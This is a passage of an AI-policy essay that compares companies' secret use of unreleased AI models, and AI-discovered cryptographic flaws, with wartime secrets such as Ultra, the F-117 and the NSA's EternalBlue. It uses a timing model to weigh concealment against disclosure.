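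Writers on AI policy more often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from them. Several discuss the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In one, Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got through the project's security. He expects that key ideas about AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory.

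Others see the nuclear precedent as a model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that American law on nuclear secrets could guide the classification of dangerous AI research. It also notes that scientists had openly discovered the bomb's basic physics over the preceding decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the matter as unsettled and asks researchers to study how the Manhattan Project protected its information.

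Comparisons with stealth tend to be more general. Westwick, for example, drew lessons from it for emerging technologies. None of these works compares cover stories, timing and disclosure in detail, so most of the parallels below are inferences from the historical record and should carry less weight than the history itself.

### Disguising the use of a model

Before attacking a convoy, the British had to send an aircraft that the crews would see, so that the sighting would seem to explain the attack. A company that uses a hidden model to write software doesn't need a cover story like this, because customers see only a finished product that people could have written. If anyone asks, the company can truthfully say that its engineers use AI. This need not reveal the hidden model, since the company also sells other models publicly. The Allies similarly credited Ultra's discoveries to lower-grade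 signals intelligence, which the Germans already expected them to have.

An invented example shows how little a rival would learn from a company's launches. Suppose a hidden model raises the company's chance of launching an impressive new feature in any month from 50 to 60 per cent. Each launch is then only 1.2 times as likely with the model as without it, compared with 16 times for the unexplained convoy losses in the earlier example. A rival that initially put the chance of a hidden model at 10 per cent would raise its estimate to only about 16 per cent after three launches and 41 per cent after ten. By the tenth launch, the hidden model might no longer be better than the rival's own.

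A company would also have to hide the model from some of its own staff. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an online essay about AI systems that rapidly build better ones, argues that AI could make this easier. A few researchers could direct thousands of AI workers. These workers cannot leave the building, and the company can read every message they send. AI assistants could also give each employee only the information needed for a particular task. The Allies could never watch the people they told about Ultra as closely as a company can watch its AI workers.

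The disguise fails when a model does something people could not plausibly have done, or when the owner has to act on what it found. A government, for example, cannot tell people to replace vulnerable encryption without revealing that someone has learned to break it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December the NSA and two other government bodies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Within a week the press had named a likely target. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messages and banking apps.

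### Timing

In Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, the best policy depends heavily on a secret's chances of surviving if it is unused (P) and if it is used (S). For an AI model, survival has to mean that its owner is still ahead, because the model keeps working after rivals catch up.

Recent estimates put that lead at a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long models that anyone can download took to match the scores of the best commercial ones. On 3 December 2026 the leading Chinese model of this kind was 93 days behind and the leading American one 177 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in hacking and computer security at six to seven months.

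The largest companies are closer to one another. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI shared first place on an index of general ability, with Google's best model close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). All these figures compare public models. A company may be further ahead in private, as Raschka notes, but its rivals have unreleased models too.

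If a lead lasts three months on average, with the same risk of ending each month, P is about 0.67 a month. Nobody has measured S, but 0.65 is a reasonable guess if internal use reveals almost nothing. A month's delay matters little, so the discount factor w can be 0.99.

If the owner uses the model in every period, the equation reduces to the average gain divided by 1 − wS. With the uneven payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the average gain is 10.5, and the secret is worth 10.5 / 0.3565, or about 29.5. Waiting for a payoff of at least 8 lowers the value to 26.9, because each use reduces the secret's future value by only about 0.6, which is less than the smallest payoff.

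The table compares this with two other cases. The weapon's value of P corresponds to an average life of about eight years, somewhat shorter than American intelligence expected for stealth.

| Secret | P per month | S per month | Best policy with payoffs from 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model used quietly inside a company | 0.67 | 0.65 | Use it every time |
| The same model, used in a way that helps rivals copy it | 0.67 | 0.30 | Wait for at least 8 |
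| A weapon like the F-117 | 0.99 | 0.70 | Wait for 32 |

The result for quiet internal use does not depend on the exact guess for S. The owner should use the advantage on every occasion, even the least valuable, unless S falls below about 0.63, or about 0.53 if payoffs range from 1 to 6.

Axelrod and Iliev also found that when the stakes hardly change, the best policy is to use a secret as soon and for as long as possible. Their example was a criminal with stolen credit card details. A company whose engineers need software written every day faces similarly steady stakes.

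The calculation explains why a company would want to use a hidden model constantly, but it can't show that doing so is wise. It leaves out the damage a poorly tested model could do inside the company. As with Window, it also leaves out gradual decline of the advantage, and rivals usually close a lead little by little.

### Software flaws and the example of EternalBlue

A software flaw found by an AI model fits the definition of a clandestine capability much better than the model itself does, because the flaw loses its value once it is fixed. An agency that keeps such a flaw for spying faces much the same choice as the Allies did with a decrypt, except that much of the harm from its silence falls on other people.

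EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows file sharing, shows how large that downside can be. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about. They kept the flaw secret because the tool brought in a great deal of intelligence.

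After someone obtained the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. On 12 May a program called WannaCry began using it to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

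EternalBlue looked like an excellent secret in the timing model for most of its life, because it survived years of use and kept producing intelligence. But the model includes only the owner's gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw brings an agency an average gain of 3.5 units a month, and that each month there is a 2 per cent chance that someone steals or rediscovers it and does 300 units of damage to other people. The expected damage is 6 units a month. The agency has a reason to keep the flaw secret, although everyone else would be better off if it disclosed it.

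This problem was smaller with Ultra, because Britain did not protect its own secrets with German Enigma machines. Hospitals in Britain and offices in the United States, however, ran the same Windows software as the NSA's targets.

Disclosure would not have protected everyone at once, either. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study that found about 30 per cent of disclosed flaws were still unpatched after a month. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it. An earlier warning from the NSA would have given them years instead of weeks to do so.

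AI makes it harder to justify keeping a flaw secret for long, because several companies are searching for flaws with similar models. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that the more effort people put into finding flaws, the sooner someone else will rediscover any particular one. The December findings fit this prediction. According to the report that Tangermann relayed, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI replicated it in November. Such rediscoveries were rare in the browser study that Axelrod and Iliev used to estimate P.

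One example is not enough to establish a rate, and OpenAI may have had a hint. Before the announcement, there were rumours that companies were keeping such discoveries secret, though Mowshowitz, who recounted them in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), thought many were unfounded. A researcher who hears that a weakness exists has a much better reason to keep looking for it.

The companies and the government chose to warn people about the danger while withholding the method. This makes sense for cryptography, which takes years to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to spend several years changing their own systems and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. They say the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public, but outsiders can't check this without the details.

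### What a company gives up

An Allied commander without a suitable cover story might cancel an attack to protect Ultra. A company can keep using a hidden model in its own work, so it mostly gives up the benefits of outside use, such as sales and the chance to learn about faults and new uses from customers and independent testers. The public also loses whatever good the model could have done.

Companies may not see withholding a model as much of a sacrifice. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Ten mentioned the shortage of computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot also run research. One former employee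 of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do the work of researchers paid $1 million.

Ten interviewees also thought that financial pressure would push companies to release such models. A start-up founder pointed out that companies must show investors growing revenue to raise billions of dollars a year, which makes holding a model back expensive. The interviews show how people in the field reason, but they don't reliably show how common each opinion is, because only 25 of the 182 researchers Field and colleagues invited took part.

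Delay can also benefit the public. AI Frontiers calls the months before release an "adaptation buffer" in which defenders could use a new model to find and repair flaws. But *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a long delay followed by a sudden release could leave society less prepared than a series of small steps would. The owner of a wartime secret did not have to worry about whether the public was ready for it.

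### How an AI secret gets out

Winterbotham waited nearly thirty years to write about Ultra, whereas an AI researcher can join a competitor within weeks and bring an understanding of what worked and what failed. RAND, an American research organisation, distinguishes this know-how from a model's weights, the numbers a company produces by training it. A company can keep the weights in a few guarded places, but the know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

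An employee who wanted to warn the public might have more trouble than one who wanted to help a rival. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that outsiders would dismiss a claim about a remarkable hidden model as more hype, unless the employee could produce documents or examples of the model's work. The essay calls a secret burst of AI-driven progress "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". Huge data centres are hard to hide, but from outside they look much the same whether they are serving customers or running a secret project.

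Theft is a greater danger to an AI company than Soviet spying was to Ultra. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that China could steal an internal model and use it to make cheaper ones. The Soviets were content to let Ultra continue, but a competitor that stole a model's weights would want to use them, and could do so at once if it had enough chips.

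Accidents can also reveal a secret model. Krishna, in *#156 Mythos*, describes how a data leak at Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos in March 2026, before the company had announced it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using hackers, spies and whistleblowers to check that countries keep their promises, and governments can use the same methods to learn about secret projects.

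| Route | Ultra and the F-117 | Unreleased AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Former staff | A memoir after nearly thirty years | A move to a rival within weeks |
| Financial disclosure | Governments hid the spending | Share filings describe internal use |
| Accident | Two crashes exposed the F-117's unit | A data leak exposed Mythos |
| Spying | Moscow learned of Ultra and kept quiet | A thief could run the stolen model |
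| Rivals' own progress | Played little part | Usually ends the lead |

### Where the analogy breaks down

**An AI advantage can grow with use.** An AI model that helps with AI research may help its owner build a better model. With Ultra, one decrypt sometimes helped the Allies solve another, but reading German messages did not produce steadily better codebreaking machines. In the timing model, using a secret never raises its chance of survival. If internal use raised the chance of still leading next month from 0.67 to 0.75, each use would add about 3.2 to the secret's future value, on top of the immediate gain. The owner would then have a reason to use the AI model even for work that had no value in itself.

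Whether a lead grows depends on how fast rivals are progressing. Suppose one company starts three months ahead and AI doubles its pace. If its rival gets no faster, the gap after a year will equal fifteen months of progress at the old speed. If both double their pace, the gap will stay at three months of progress at the old speed, which the rival can now cover in six weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but the near tie between leading companies in October suggests that its rivals were also moving quickly.

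**AI companies want attention.** They need to impress customers, investors and possible recruits, whereas Britain had almost nothing to gain by boasting about Ultra during the war. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. These attacks did not affect systems in use, so Anthropic could publicise them safely. Its later discoveries did affect systems in use, and it withheld the methods behind them. The public record will therefore contain many impressive results that do little harm and fewer of the dangerous ones.

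**Imitation ends the advantage.** Germany could have shut the Allies out by changing its ciphers, but a company that learns everything about a rival's hidden model cannot disable it. It can only build or steal something as good. Window, which Britain withheld for fear that Germany would copy it, is therefore a better precedent than Ultra. But Britain could wait because Germany was also holding back, whereas AI companies keep building whether or not their rivals release anything.

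**AI companies keep secrets in peacetime.** Most people in wartime Britain would have accepted that their government had to hide how it was fighting Germany. AI companies mostly justify secrecy by citing competition and security, and the public has not agreed to secrecy for either reason. Zaidi and Dafoe, in one of the studies Hatz reviewed, argue that secrecy can damage an organisation's decisions and the trust it needs to cooperate with others.

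The cryptography case has begun to blur this difference. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause AI research into cryptography, partly because officials feared that China could steal it, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. According to *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Reuters confirmed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped. Asking companies not to look for more weaknesses goes further than telling them to conceal those they had found. Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

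### Whether to rely on these precedents

The best argument for using old cases is that they are finished, so historians can compare what the British believed about German suspicions with what the Germans actually wrote. Nobody can yet do that for two AI companies. Hatz also argues that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because finding out why an old policy would not work for AI is informative. Under the timing model, for example, the best policy is patience for the F-117 but constant use for an AI model, because the two advantages are likely to last for different lengths of time.

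Critics of the nuclear analogy have raised differences that also count against this comparison. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and outsiders have difficulty detecting it. A comparison with wartime codebreaking can also make ordinary commercial secrecy sound like a patriotic duty, and it may encourage officials to treat every rival as an enemy. Finally, two cases, Ultra and the F-117, are too few to establish a rule.

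The historical cases are also unusual. People still study Ultra because it stayed secret through the war and then became public. A codebreaking success that the enemy noticed after a week would have left much less to study, and one that is still secret has left no public record. An AI company that expects to keep a secret for years because Britain did is probably too optimistic, especially if three other companies are looking for the same thing.

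The precedents are strong enough to guide decisions about software flaws. The owner of a flaw knows what capability it would lose by disclosing it, and EternalBlue shows that other people may be harmed if the flaw stays secret. The precedents are much less useful for a model that a company uses to build its successor, because neither Ultra nor the F-117 could improve itself while hidden.
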